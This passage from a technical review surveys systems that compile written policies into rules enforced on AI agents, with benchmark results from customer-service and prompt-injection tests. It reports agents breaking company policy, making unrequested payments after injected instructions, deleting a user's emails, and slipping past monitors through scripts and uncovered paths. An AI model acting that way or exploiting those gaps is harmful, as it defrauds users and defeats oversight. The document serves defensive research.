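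The telecom binding blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). About half of the successful conversations contained such a request, and the faulty rule would have interfered with nearly all of those. The same rule applied to `resume_line`, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction, so the right repair was to detach it from the payment request tool.

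NOMOS flags a binding if it refuses at least 90% of these calls. Yu and colleagues chose that threshold with the telecom error in mind, and that error is still the only one the replay has caught. The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail domains, where the highest refusal rate was 5 of 6 calls, for the airline's booking tool. Most refusals there occurred because the monitor accepts each confirmation for only one change, while the recorded agent often made a second change on the same "yes".

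A benchmark can score a conversation as successful even if the agent broke the policy along the way, so some of the refusals may be correct. The recording also continues unchanged after a refusal, whereas a live agent would try something else. Low refusal rates are hard to interpret too. Twelve of the 24 retail bindings refused nothing in the replay, which may mean that they guard against rare violations or that they are too weak to catch any.

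### Errors that pass both tests

The basic-economy rule is wrong because it blocks `update_reservation_flights` entirely. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights in a basic-economy booking but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin, and the agent uses this tool for both. Yu and colleagues examined every refusal the replayed airline rules produced in successful conversations. This rule accounted for 15 of them, all for attempts to change only the cabin. At least four were plainly false refusals. In the other 11, a language model acting as judge also objected to the call, but on grounds such as the price, which the rule does not check.

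None of NOMOS's safeguards could have caught this error. The rule is structurally sound because its predicate, tool and argument all exist. The majority vote removes unstable readings but keeps a misreading that most runs share. The replay came closer to catching the error, but the refusal rate for the tool as a whole was 72%, below the threshold.

Comparing the compiled rules with hand-written ones didn't expose the mistake either, because the hand-written rules contained it too. Yu and colleagues had written a reference set of 16 airline rules, and it agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made over the full set of recordings. Palumbo and colleagues worked from the same document, but their airline policy for FORGE denies a change to a basic-economy booking only if the change alters the flights, so it allows a cabin upgrade that the other rules refuse.

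Other rules are too weak. For AgentDojo's travel tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy under which the agent may create a calendar event only if the user asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for any change, so if the user has asked for an email to be sent, an injected instruction can make the agent add an event. In another compilation of the same policy, the model chose a predicate that does check the title, so whether the gap appeared depended on random variation in the translation.

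A compiler can also omit a clause or a binding. The retail policy requires confirmation before any action that updates the database, but the compiled rule doesn't guard `modify_user_address`, which changes the address on a customer's profile. The monitor doesn't report such an omission because it has no rule to apply.

The static checks look for most faults one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules. Suppose one rule blocks the identity check until the agent has opened the customer's account, and another blocks opening the account until the identity check is done. Both rules pass because neither blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition, but together they prevent the agent from ever doing either step. Yu and colleagues used NOMOS's own vocabulary to write a two-rule file with this kind of flaw, and the monitor loaded it without reporting a problem.

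### Other ways to validate a translation

FORGE's translator uses two main checks. The first, coverage, looks for requirements without rules and rules without requirements. To do this, the translator breaks the policy into numbered requirements and labels each rule with the requirement it implements. The second check is faithfulness, which Yu and colleagues call entailment. A language model sees only the rule and describes in English what it does, and the translator compares this description with the requirement. Hiding the original text makes the model less likely to read the intended meaning into a badly written rule. For the basic-economy rule in NOMOS, the model might write that the agent may not change a basic-economy booking at all, which is very close to the original sentence. The exception for cabin upgrades appears elsewhere in the policy, so comparing one clause with one rule could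 easily miss it.

FORGE adds a test of the rules on recorded decisions. Palumbo and colleagues run the agent without enforcement, stop at each point where the monitor would have to decide, and ask a language model whether the written policy permits the action. They revise the rules until their verdicts match the model's or they conclude that the model was mistaken. The same model also translates the policy into rules, so if it misreads the policy the same way in both steps, the test misses the error.

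Palumbo and colleagues tested whether translations that agree with the judge on recorded decisions also work on new tasks. They translated the airline policy five times, using recordings from ten tasks, and all five translations agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. They then tried each translation on three other tasks, with five attempts per task. The agent completed between 67% and 100% of its attempts, depending on the translation, with a mean of 89%. It completed 100% with a hand-written policy.

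Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations in a single task. The main cause was a misplaced condition: the faulty translations required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, whereas under the airline's policy the customer's reason matters only if travel insurance is the basis for cancelling. The recordings contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so a rule forbidding every cancellation fit the labels as well as the correct rule did. The percentages are rough because there were only three test tasks, but the problem isn't specific to those tasks. Recorded decisions can't expose an overly strict rule unless they include a legitimate action that the rule would block.

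The judge may also be wrong about plain facts. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review a sample of about 160 calls and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 calls. The transcripts showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of them. For instance, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in 3, and 43 of the rest depended on how the policy was interpreted. The sample deliberately included many violations, so the disagreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, and newer models may make fewer such errors. Still, a judge that makes this many errors is a poor standard of correctness for rules that will run without supervision.

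VeriGuard relies on formal proof. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model writes the policy as code, and a verification program tries to prove that each function meets a contract. Under the contract, if certain conditions hold before the function runs, certain others must hold afterwards. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the system revises the code and tries again. A successful proof is stronger than NOMOS's checks because it covers every input that meets the starting conditions. But each policy needs a formal contract, which may misstate the English sentence. While the agent runs, VeriGuard also uses a language model to match the agent's data to the arguments of the verified code, and an error in that matching can give a correct function false facts.

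Zwerdling and colleagues treat the problem as software testing. In Yu and colleagues' account, a language model generates examples of compliance and violation for each tool, and the system derives tests from them and regenerates the guard code until the tests pass. The researchers then score the result on 61 separate handwritten tests. Tests can catch errors of meaning that static checks miss, such as the blocked cabin upgrade, but only if a person or model includes that case. Mondl and colleagues, who translate instructions into the policy language Cedar, use an existing analyser to find rules that conflict or have no effect.

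### The ideal criterion

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a perfect translation as one where the written and compiled policies give the same decision on every action in every state the system can reach. The paper calls this mutual entailment. The basic-economy rule fails this test because it forbids an upgrade that the written policy allows, and the calendar rule fails because it allows an event that the written policy forbids.

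Nobody can check this criterion directly, because N can often be read in more than one way. The airline policy, for example, tells the agent to obtain "explicit user confirmation (yes)" before it changes a booking. Yu and colleagues interpret this as requiring a new confirmation for each attempt. When a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again, their monitor blocked the second attempt, and the agent handed the customer to a human. Palumbo and colleagues' version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. The wording does not settle which reading is right, and the choice has large effects. Just letting one "yes" cover several announced changes nearly halves the violation rate that Yu and colleagues measured for an unmonitored airline agent.

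Any automated judge of whether N and P agree will therefore make some errors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three ways to make the problem more manageable, all of which it presents as open research problems. The first is to fix the meaning of the terms that rules use, such as which data count as sensitive. NOMOS does part of this with its closed vocabulary, but a person still has to write a program for each predicate, and that program may not match what the word means in the policy. The second is to restrict the form of the written policy or of the rules until agreement can be checked reliably. The third is to build translators with a limit on how far P can depart from N, and that can update P as the task changes. NOMOS can count the defects it is able to detect, but it can't measure how much disagreement remains.

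## How the quarantined environment sends every action through the policy

Even a correct rule has no effect on an action that never reaches the reference monitor, so the guarantee depends on the isolation condition. Engineers try to meet this condition with a quarantined environment, which starts with no exits. They then open a few that lead to the monitor. This way, they don't have to find and check every route by which an agent might reach a file, a server or another program.

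### IronCurtain's rules and two kinds of isolation

According to the IronCurtain project site, an ordinary AI personal assistant holds its owner's credentials, reads untrusted emails and web pages, and runs arbitrary code, with nothing separating the three. One malicious email can be enough to leak the owner's data. Provos's design keeps the credentials and the authority to act outside the agent's environment.

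Provos calls the owner's written policy a constitution. The two sentences about git compile into these rules:

| Rule | Commands | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `allow-git-local-read-ops` | `git_status`, `git_log`, `git_diff`, `git_show`, `git_blame` | allow |
| `allow-git-local-write-ops` | `git_add`, `git_commit`, `git_branch`, `git_checkout`, `git_merge` | allow |
| `escalate-git-remote-ops` | `git_push`, `git_pull`, `git_fetch`, `git_clone` | escalate |

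A language model translates the constitution into rules, using a library of verified building blocks. Other components generate test cases, compare the rules with the constitution and revise them. The rules can still cover less than the constitution does. The owner's two sentences together cover every git operation, but the rules name only 14 commands, so any other git command is uncovered.

IronCurtain's tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent reaches these servers in one of two ways.

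In Code Mode, the model writes short programs in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. The programs run in an isolated copy of a JavaScript engine with no access to files, the network or environment variables, which often hold keys. They can only call a fixed set of functions, and IronCurtain turns each call into a request to an MCP server. Provos took the idea from Kenton Varda and Sunil Pai of Cloudflare, who proposed it because models have seen far more real code than examples of tool calls and so are better at writing code than at making tool calls. He explains in *IronCurtain* that this arrangement also gave him a single point through which every action has to pass.

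Docker Mode is for agents that can't work through short snippets, such as Claude Code. It runs them in a container without a network. The container has two exits, both of them sockets, which are connections between programs on the same machine. One leads to the trusted process, which holds the compiled policy, and the other leads to a proxy for requests to the model's provider.

The compiled policy applies only to actions that would reach something outside the container. The agent can run any command inside it. This makes indirect actions easier to handle. If the agent writes a script that tries to push code to a remote server, the push fails because the container has no network, so IronCurtain doesn't have to analyze the script.

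The channel to the model's provider needs more care because tools that run on the provider's servers would bypass the policy unless the proxy blocks them.

### How the trusted process decides

According to *IronCurtain*, every tool call goes through the same checks, whichever mode the agent uses:

1. The trusted process applies fixed rules that don't come from the constitution. It denies access to protected paths, such as the constitution itself and the audit logs, allows access to paths inside the sandbox, and rejects unknown tools.
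2. It then checks each argument against the compiled rules and applies the most restrictive result. For example, if a call would copy a file from an allowed folder to one that needs approval, the whole call waits for approval.
3. If the verdict is to escalate, the owner decides, unless the owner has turned on an optional automatic approver.
4. The trusted process sends an approved call to the MCP server, which runs in its own operating-system sandbox with minimal permissions. The result returns to the agent by the same route.

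Checking each argument separately keeps the rules simple, but it seems to exclude limits that depend on two arguments together, such as a higher payment limit for the landlord than for other payees.

Escalation works only if the agent can't fake the owner's answer. In Docker Mode, the owner opens a command line on the host computer and types `/approve` or `/deny`. According to the IronCurtain project site, the host captures this text before anything enters the container, so the agent can't forge or influence it.

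Credentials also stay outside the quarantined environment. In Docker Mode, the container receives a fake key for the model's service, in a format that passes the agent's own checks. When the agent sends a request, the proxy replaces the fake key with the real one and forwards the request. Anthropic applies the same principle in its own products, arguing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that if credentials never enter a sandbox, no user, attacker or model can steal them from it. The fake key protects the real one from theft, but the agent can still send harmful requests that the proxy completes with the real key, so those requests need separate rules.

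Provos's post gives no measurements of IronCurtain's speed or of the attacks it stops. He says IronCurtain can limit the damage from prompt injection and from a model's gradual drift away from its instructions in a long session, but can't prevent either.

### Strands Box and rules with a shared history

The git rules above depend only on the command. Strands Box, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as an open-source preview in October 2026, also supports rules that depend on what the agent did earlier. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes a sandbox built on Seatbelt, the isolation mechanism in Apple's macOS, with four checkpoints:

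- a shell interpreter for commands
- a Python interpreter for code
- a broker for calls to MCP servers
- a gateway for network traffic.

Each checkpoint gets its decisions from the same engine. The engine applies rules written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS made open source in 2026, and denies anything it checks unless a rule permits it.

All four checkpoints also write to one event history. Suppose a rule forbids web requests after the agent has read a file from the customer-data folder. If each checkpoint kept its own history, the agent could read the file with a shell command and send it with a Python script, and neither checkpoint would record both steps. With a shared history, the rule applies no matter how the agent read the file.

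Other example policies from AWS allow `git push` only after the tests have passed, limit a payment service to $100 a day, and let an agent post to Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth post fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell it should wait.

InfoQ (2026) points out that Dogwood's policies are meaningless without a trustworthy event log, and that the log needs its own retention policy because it contains sensitive data. AWS plans to let Dogwood express what must eventually happen, which would require a mechanism that can take actions as well as block them.

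Strands Box deliberately leaves direct file access uncovered. A user can grant the agent this access to specific files in a configuration file called `box.toml`. The operating system confines the agent to those files, but its reads and writes never reach the policy engine or the history. If a user grants the customer-data folder this way, the rule on web requests stops working, because the history doesn't include the agent's reads and the gateway treats the next request as if none had happened. The user can prevent this by not granting direct access to the folder, so that the agent has to reach it through one of the interpreters.

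Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on safety and policy for agents, wrote the company's post about Strands Box. In an earlier post, *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), he defined an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop, and compared agent safety to a box that needs a lid. According to the Strands Box post, as quoted by Help Net Security, the design has a larger trusted computing base than the alternatives, including complicated parts such as interpreters and programs that intercept network protocols. Brooker concedes that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug here could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively.

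The concession matters because Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to test exhaustively, and a shell interpreter is far too large for that. But the policy needs the interpreters to apply rules to the steps inside a script. A plain container needs less additional code, but it gives the policy much less information about what the agent is doing.

AWS made a different trade-off in Rex, an earlier open-source project. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026), an agent writes its scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. To open a file, use the network or signal another process, a script must call Rex's functions, which check each request against a policy written in the Cedar language before making it to the operating system. Rex therefore doesn't have to interpret ordinary shell commands,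 but the agent has to work in a language that few existing tools use.

Brooker acknowledges that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, but says that frontier coding agents already write them well. AWS has since added Greenlight, a service in preview that drafts policies with a language model and can deploy them to Strands Box. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service uses formal logic to find conflicting rules and paths to resources the agent shouldn't reach, and shows which recorded calls a new rule would block. Like the similar checks in NOMOS, these can miss a rule that is consistent with all the others but misstates what the company wrote.

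### Enforcement in the kernel

A program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A check in the kernel therefore also covers the scripts and programs that an agent starts, however indirectly.

Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a Linux sandbox that runs without administrator rights. It divides a policy's rules by when their verdicts are known. Some rules, such as which folders a program may read or which network ports it may use, don't depend on anything the program does at run time. Before the program starts, Sandlock compiles these rules into two existing kernel mechanisms: Landlock, which restricts files, ports and communication between processes, and seccomp, which filters system calls. The kernel then enforces the rules by itself.

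Other rules depend on details known only when the program makes a call, such as the server it is trying to reach. For these, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a small supervisor outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. Sandlock also won't run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs, because a sandbox that silently fails to start provides no protection.

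A program asks for a connection by giving the kernel a pointer to the address in memory. If the supervisor checked the address there and then let the call continue, the kernel would read the memory again, and another part of the program might have changed it by then. So the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Rex reduces a similar risk with files by referring, where possible, to a file it has already opened rather than to a path that could change.

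Checking the address isn't always enough, because one server can host many services. Sandlock can also apply rules to the method, host and path of a web request, for example to allow downloads from a site but no uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, and Sandlock can apply these rules to it only if the confined program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt it. If the program doesn't, the supervisor can check only the address.

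Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. In one example, the first stage reads a private file and passes the contents to a second stage that can't open the file's folder. Similarly, a developer could block network access for the stage that reads untrusted web pages. But Sandlock doesn't control what passes between the stages, so a compromised first stage can still pass misleading text to the next one.

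*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the policy into the kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel, to enforce rules about sequences of events. One rule stops the agent from running `git commit` unless `go test` has finished successfully since the source code last changed.

To enforce rules about how data moves, ActPlane labels processes, files and network endpoints. A process that reads a file of secret keys gets the file's label, and the label spreads to whatever that process writes or starts. If a labelled process then tries to contact an outside server, a rule can block the connection. FORGE spreads labels in much the same way, but across the agent's messages and tool calls.

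A matching rule can have one of three effects. `block` stops a system call before it happens, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. Only `block` meets the strict definition of complete mediation, because `kill`, which the commit rule uses, and `notify` both let the operation happen first.

The agent can't remove or weaken the rules it inherits from a trusted process, which loads them before the agent starts. It can add rules for itself and its sub-agents, but Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for the inherited rules, because a compromised agent could write useless ones.

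Both papers report low overheads:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Start a trivial command | About 5 ms added (a Docker container took about 44 times as long in total) |
| Sandlock | Write to a Redis database | 75,200 requests per second, against 75,500 without the sandbox |
| Sandlock | Exchange a short network message through the supervisor | 55 µs, against 20 µs |
| ActPlane | Replay 68 recorded agent actions with 32 rules | 1.9% slower |
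| ActPlane | Build the Linux kernel with 32 rules | 6.5% slower (up to 8.4% with 100 rules) |
| ActPlane | Open a file with 100 rules | 13.4 µs, against 0.58 µs |

These delays hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for each response from its model. But each group measured its own system on a single machine, and ActPlane's figures come from runs in which no action triggered a rule. The two papers also share an author, Yusheng Zheng. The papers are good evidence that kernel enforcement is fast enough for such agents, but much weaker evidence that it is secure. Wang and Zheng's security test consisted of ten simple checks, all of which Sandlock passed.

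### What kernel enforcement catches and misses

Zheng and colleagues tested whether kernel enforcement catches actions that a check on tool calls misses. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and had a language model produce 114 recordings in which an agent broke one of them. The agent broke the rule directly through a tool call in a third of the recordings, through a script it had written earlier in another third, and through a file that looked harmless in the rest.

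ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and they almost never correctly handled violations hidden in harmless-looking files. Most of ActPlane's errors came from translating the rules. When the researchers showed the translating model what it had missed and let it revise those rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. They measured the improvement on the same recordings, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new recordings.

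The test also shows why a refusal should come with an explanation. Zheng and colleagues ran a version of ActPlane that gave the agent only a generic error. This version detected nearly as many violations, but the agent then complied in 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% when it was told which rule it had broken and how to satisfy it. IronCurtain and Strands Box also give the agent a reason for each refusal.

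A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead to unsafe actions. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. In some of the other 28, the harm was in a chat message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane doesn't examine. In others, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database. The policy had a suitable rule for these changes, but the agent reached the same effect by a path that ActPlane's kernel checks didn't cover, so mediation was incomplete even with enforcement in the kernel.

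Kernel rules can also identify an action too narrowly. A rule about the program `git` doesn't match another program that does the same job, although ActPlane can still check the files that program writes and the connections it makes. Wang and Zheng warn that Sandlock's check on command names has the same weakness, and they treat the check as a warning signal, not a barrier. Both systems also assume that the kernel is sound. Linux is far larger than the operating system that Anderson thought nobody could verify. Wang and Zheng recommend a lightweight virtual machine instead for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

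### What each layer can check

A rule can only use the information available where the check takes place:

| Layer | System calls | File paths | Network addresses | Tool arguments | Meaning | Example of an enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel filter (Sandlock's fixed rules) | yes | yes | ports only | no | no | No program may read outside the project folder |
| Supervisor (Sandlock) | selected calls | mostly left to the kernel | yes | no, but web requests if decrypted | no | Programs may download from this site but not upload |
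| Kernel engine with history (ActPlane) | yes | yes | yes | no, but the arguments of commands | no | The agent may commit code only if tests have passed since the last edit |
| Interpreter (Strands Box, Rex) | the operations that lead to them | yes | yes | no, but the operations in a script | no | No script may delete a log file |
| Tool-call monitor (IronCurtain, FORGE) | no | if they are arguments | if they are arguments | yes | no | The assistant may pay only known payees |
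| Human or model that approves actions | no | if the request shows them | if the request shows them | if the request shows them | partly | None with a fixed verdict |

In the bank example, the kernel would record an encrypted connection to the payment server. That is enough to stop the assistant from contacting any other server, but not to distinguish a payment to the attacker's account, 7731, from one to the plumber. The tool-call monitor has the recipient and the amount, so it can apply the rule on known payees.

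IronCurtain and Strands Box therefore combine the two layers. Strands Box's gateway can also connect the layers because it holds the real keys, so a program that got around the other checkpoints would still need the gateway to sign its request.

No compiled rule in any of these layers can evaluate meaning, so none would stop the payment to the landlord that the doctored invoice requests. A person asked to approve the payment could notice that the customer never wanted it, but only if the approval request shows where the instruction came from. If the panel shows only the landlord's name and the sum of 420, the payment looks like the one the customer makes every month.

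## Benchmark results on the cases that rules cover

Three research groups have run working agents under a compiled policy and counted the forbidden actions that still got through and the legitimate tasks that the agents could no longer finish. Most of their results come from two public benchmarks, τ²-bench and AgentDojo.

### How the benchmarks score an agent

In τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent serves that customer using tools and a written company policy. The airline domain has 50 tasks and the retail domain has 114. After each conversation, a program compares the company's records with the correct final state. For some retail tasks, a language model also judges statements about the conversation.

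The benchmark reports pass^k, which estimates the probability that an agent completes the same task in all k trials. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, its score for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k trials that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 trials scores 60% on pass^1 but 30% on pass^2, because only 3 of the 10 possible pairs of trials contain two successes.

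An agent can pass even if it breaks the policy along the way, so Yu and colleagues measure violations separately. They replay the transcripts through their hand-written reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, rather than the compiled rules that NOMOS enforces.

AgentDojo tests prompt injection by giving the agent a user's request and hiding an attacker's instruction in the content the agent reads. It pairs user tasks with attacker goals in four suites: banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. The banking suite's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 pairs. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker reaches the goal. The scorer usually determines this from the final state of the simulated accounts and files. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. AgentDojo has no written policy for a compiler to translate,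 so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite.

### Policy violations in customer service

Yu and colleagues ran their 26-billion-parameter agent through every airline task five times and every retail task four times, with and without NOMOS:

| | Airline, no monitor | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no monitor | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
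| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| The same, if one "yes" may cover several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed (pass^1) | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Tasks completed in every trial | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The violation rate alone isn't enough to judge a monitor, because one that blocked nearly everything would also have few violations. In the airline domain, NOMOS refused 226 calls, and the agent made only a third as many changes as it did without NOMOS. But it also completed more tasks, since many of the refused changes would have left the records wrong. The gain in completing a task once could be due to chance, but the gains in completing it two, three or four times in a row are statistically significant. In retail,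 the agent made almost as many changes as it did without NOMOS and broke the policy much less often, so inactivity can't explain the improvement. The small fall in retail task success could easily be due to chance.

The airline tasks also happen to suit a monitor that blocks actions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the same rules raised task success from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 changes to records in 250 conversations. At least 89 of its 117 successes therefore involved no change. In such tasks the right outcome is to leave the records alone, and a monitor can achieve that by blocking changes, even if the agent has poor judgement.

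The rule that the customer must confirm each change accounted for 61% of the refusals in the airline domain and 84% in retail, so the results depend partly on how one reads that rule. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the share of retail tasks completed without a violation was already 47.1% before NOMOS, and the gain shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7. The airline gain stays significant under both readings.

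A language model can also enforce the policy, but it takes longer. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system in which a second model reads the whole conversation before each change and decides whether the policy permits it. Airline task success was about the same with PolicyGuard as with NOMOS (47.2% against 47.6%), but conversations took 74% longer on average, while NOMOS needs about 3 microseconds per decision. When a local model did the checking, the share of tasks completed in all five trials fell to 16%, half the share with NOMOS.

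Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the same tasks with three stronger agents: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Averaged over the three models, FORGE raised airline task success from 74.7% to 81.5% and retail task success from 86.3% to 87.4%. The share of airline tasks completed in all four trials rose from 58.0% to 67.3%. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

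The average gain comes from the cases where FORGE blocked a call. It blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and task success rose by 31.1 points in those 33. It blocked nothing in the other 117, so Palumbo and colleagues attribute the small differences there to chance. Stronger models still need the monitor, but they seem to need it less often.

Earlier versions of this work reported larger gains for the system. The first, PCAS, reported that policy compliance rose from 48% to 93%. The current τ²-bench results measure task success on the full task sets, so the compliance figure doesn't apply to them. Yu and colleagues cite a version that used six selected tasks, where successful trials rose from 52 to 88 out of 90. The gain over all 164 tasks is much smaller, presumably because the agents proposed no forbidden call in most of them.

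*LEANGUARD* is the most formal of the three systems. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote its rules in Lean and proved that the program that evaluates them agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what they mean. The proof doesn't cover errors in the rules themselves. They tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, once on each of 278 τ²-bench tasks, including telecom tasks.

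Without a monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 state-changing calls that the Lean rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, compared with none under LEANGUARD. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zero is guaranteed, because they count violations with the same rules that LEANGUARD enforces.

Sankar and colleagues found 33 violations in 1,390 conversations, while another group found 234 in 250. The two groups tested different models and also counted violations differently. Sankar and colleagues couldn't check from the unmonitored transcripts whether customers had consented, so their count is a lower bound that leaves out missing confirmations, the largest source of refusals in NOMOS.

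A language model also judged each conversation against the full written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without a monitor and 6.5% with LEANGUARD. Some of the conversations in that 6.5% broke clauses that the rules don't include. In others the judge was wrong. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations as violations although the records showed the customer was abroad. The judge was also one of the five models under test.

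### Prompt injection

In AgentDojo's banking suite, Yu and colleagues ran each of the 144 pairs twice. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in 46.5% of the 288 runs. With NOMOS, no payment reached the attacker's account, and the attacker achieved no other goal. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of the runs and NOMOS blocked it every time, so the model's caution doesn't explain the zero success rate. Under the same three rules, Llama-3.3-70B attempted the attacker's call in about 41% of 140 runs, and none went through.

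The agent still made some payments the user had not requested. In 8 of the 288 runs, it responded to the injection by paying someone in the user's transaction history, usually a recent dinner companion whom the injected text mentioned. NOMOS allowed these payments, which totaled less than $1,000, because the policy permits payments to known payees. With Llama, 11 of 140 runs contained such payments, worth $41,250, including $40,000 paid during a task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo counts none of these runs as a successful attack. These payments have the same cause as the payment to the landlord in the bank example.

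Yu and colleagues ran other defences on the same tasks with the same model:

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Mark untrusted text in the prompt | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Let a model choose the tools for each task | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
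| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The two defences that only change the prompt have little downside but leave most attacks working. Progent is closer to NOMOS because it also checks each call against fixed symbolic rules, but in the version tested here, a language model writes new rules from each user's request.

Progent's failures follow from that choice. Twelve of its 16 failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Rules derived from such a request can't identify the correct recipient, so Progent accepted the attacker's account number. The NOMOS rule comes from the written policy and applies however the user phrases the request. But in one of the two tasks, the genuine account number, like the attacker's, appeared only in the bill, so NOMOS refused the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent one.

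The comparison may understate Progent's performance, because its rules came from the same 26-billion-parameter model that ran the agent. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers report a 1.0% attack success rate and a 3-point drop in utility for automatically written rules across all of AgentDojo, and a 0% attack success rate for hand-written rules. The developers' published code doesn't include the hand-written rules, so Yu and colleagues couldn't test them.

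Palumbo and colleagues used a different agent, GPT-4o, and a different attack template. They ran all four suites five times, with 949 attacked runs in each round. In the configurations below, the agent also received AgentDojo's simple defence of repeating the user's request:

| Configuration | Attack success, AgentDojo's scorer | Attack success, excluding fully blocked attempts | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
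|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 14.1% | 72.5% | 83.7% |
| A model chooses the tools for each task | 3.1% | 3.1% | 69.5% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 0.2% | 63.8% | 62.5% |

Both FORGE policies bring attack success below 1%. Choosing tools for each task stopped most attacks in this test and preserved 11 points more benign utility than FORGE's better policy. Whether FORGE's lower attack rate is worth the lost utility depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. A payments assistant might need the lower rate, but one that drafts meeting notes probably doesn't.

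The two columns for attack success differ because AgentDojo's scorer counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even when the monitor blocks all of them. With Llama on the Slack suite, for example, the scorer reported a 10.5% attack success rate against NOMOS. All 11 runs counted as successes had the same attacker goal, which is scored by the calls the agent issues, and NOMOS blocked every malicious call in those runs.

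The scorer can also miss harm. In eight runs of the office suite, NOMOS stopped the Llama agent from sending data to the attacker but let it follow the injected instructions to delete the user's emails, 37 in total. The scorer counts those runs as successful defences because the attacker's full goal failed.

### The cost in legitimate work

The rules that stop attacks also stop some of what users ask for. In Yu and colleagues' tests the size of that loss varied widely between suites:

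| Suite | Attack success, no monitor | Attack success, NOMOS | Benign utility, no monitor | Benign utility, NOMOS | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 |

On Slack, the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 19 of 21 to 3, because the main rule allows the agent to write to a person, channel or web address only if the user named it. A banking customer usually names the payee or has paid them before, so the rule rarely blocks a task. A Slack user is more likely to ask the agent to summarise the article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the article's address by reading messages, which is also how it would come across an attacker's address, and the rule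 blocks both because the user named neither.

In an earlier set of Slack rules, some rules were inactive because of mismatched argument names, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded while the agent completed 57.1% of benign tasks. Repairing the rules stopped the remaining 15 attacks but reduced the share of benign tasks completed to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy might also accept targets from the organisation's own records, such as a list of existing channels, but they haven't tested whether attackers could exploit this.

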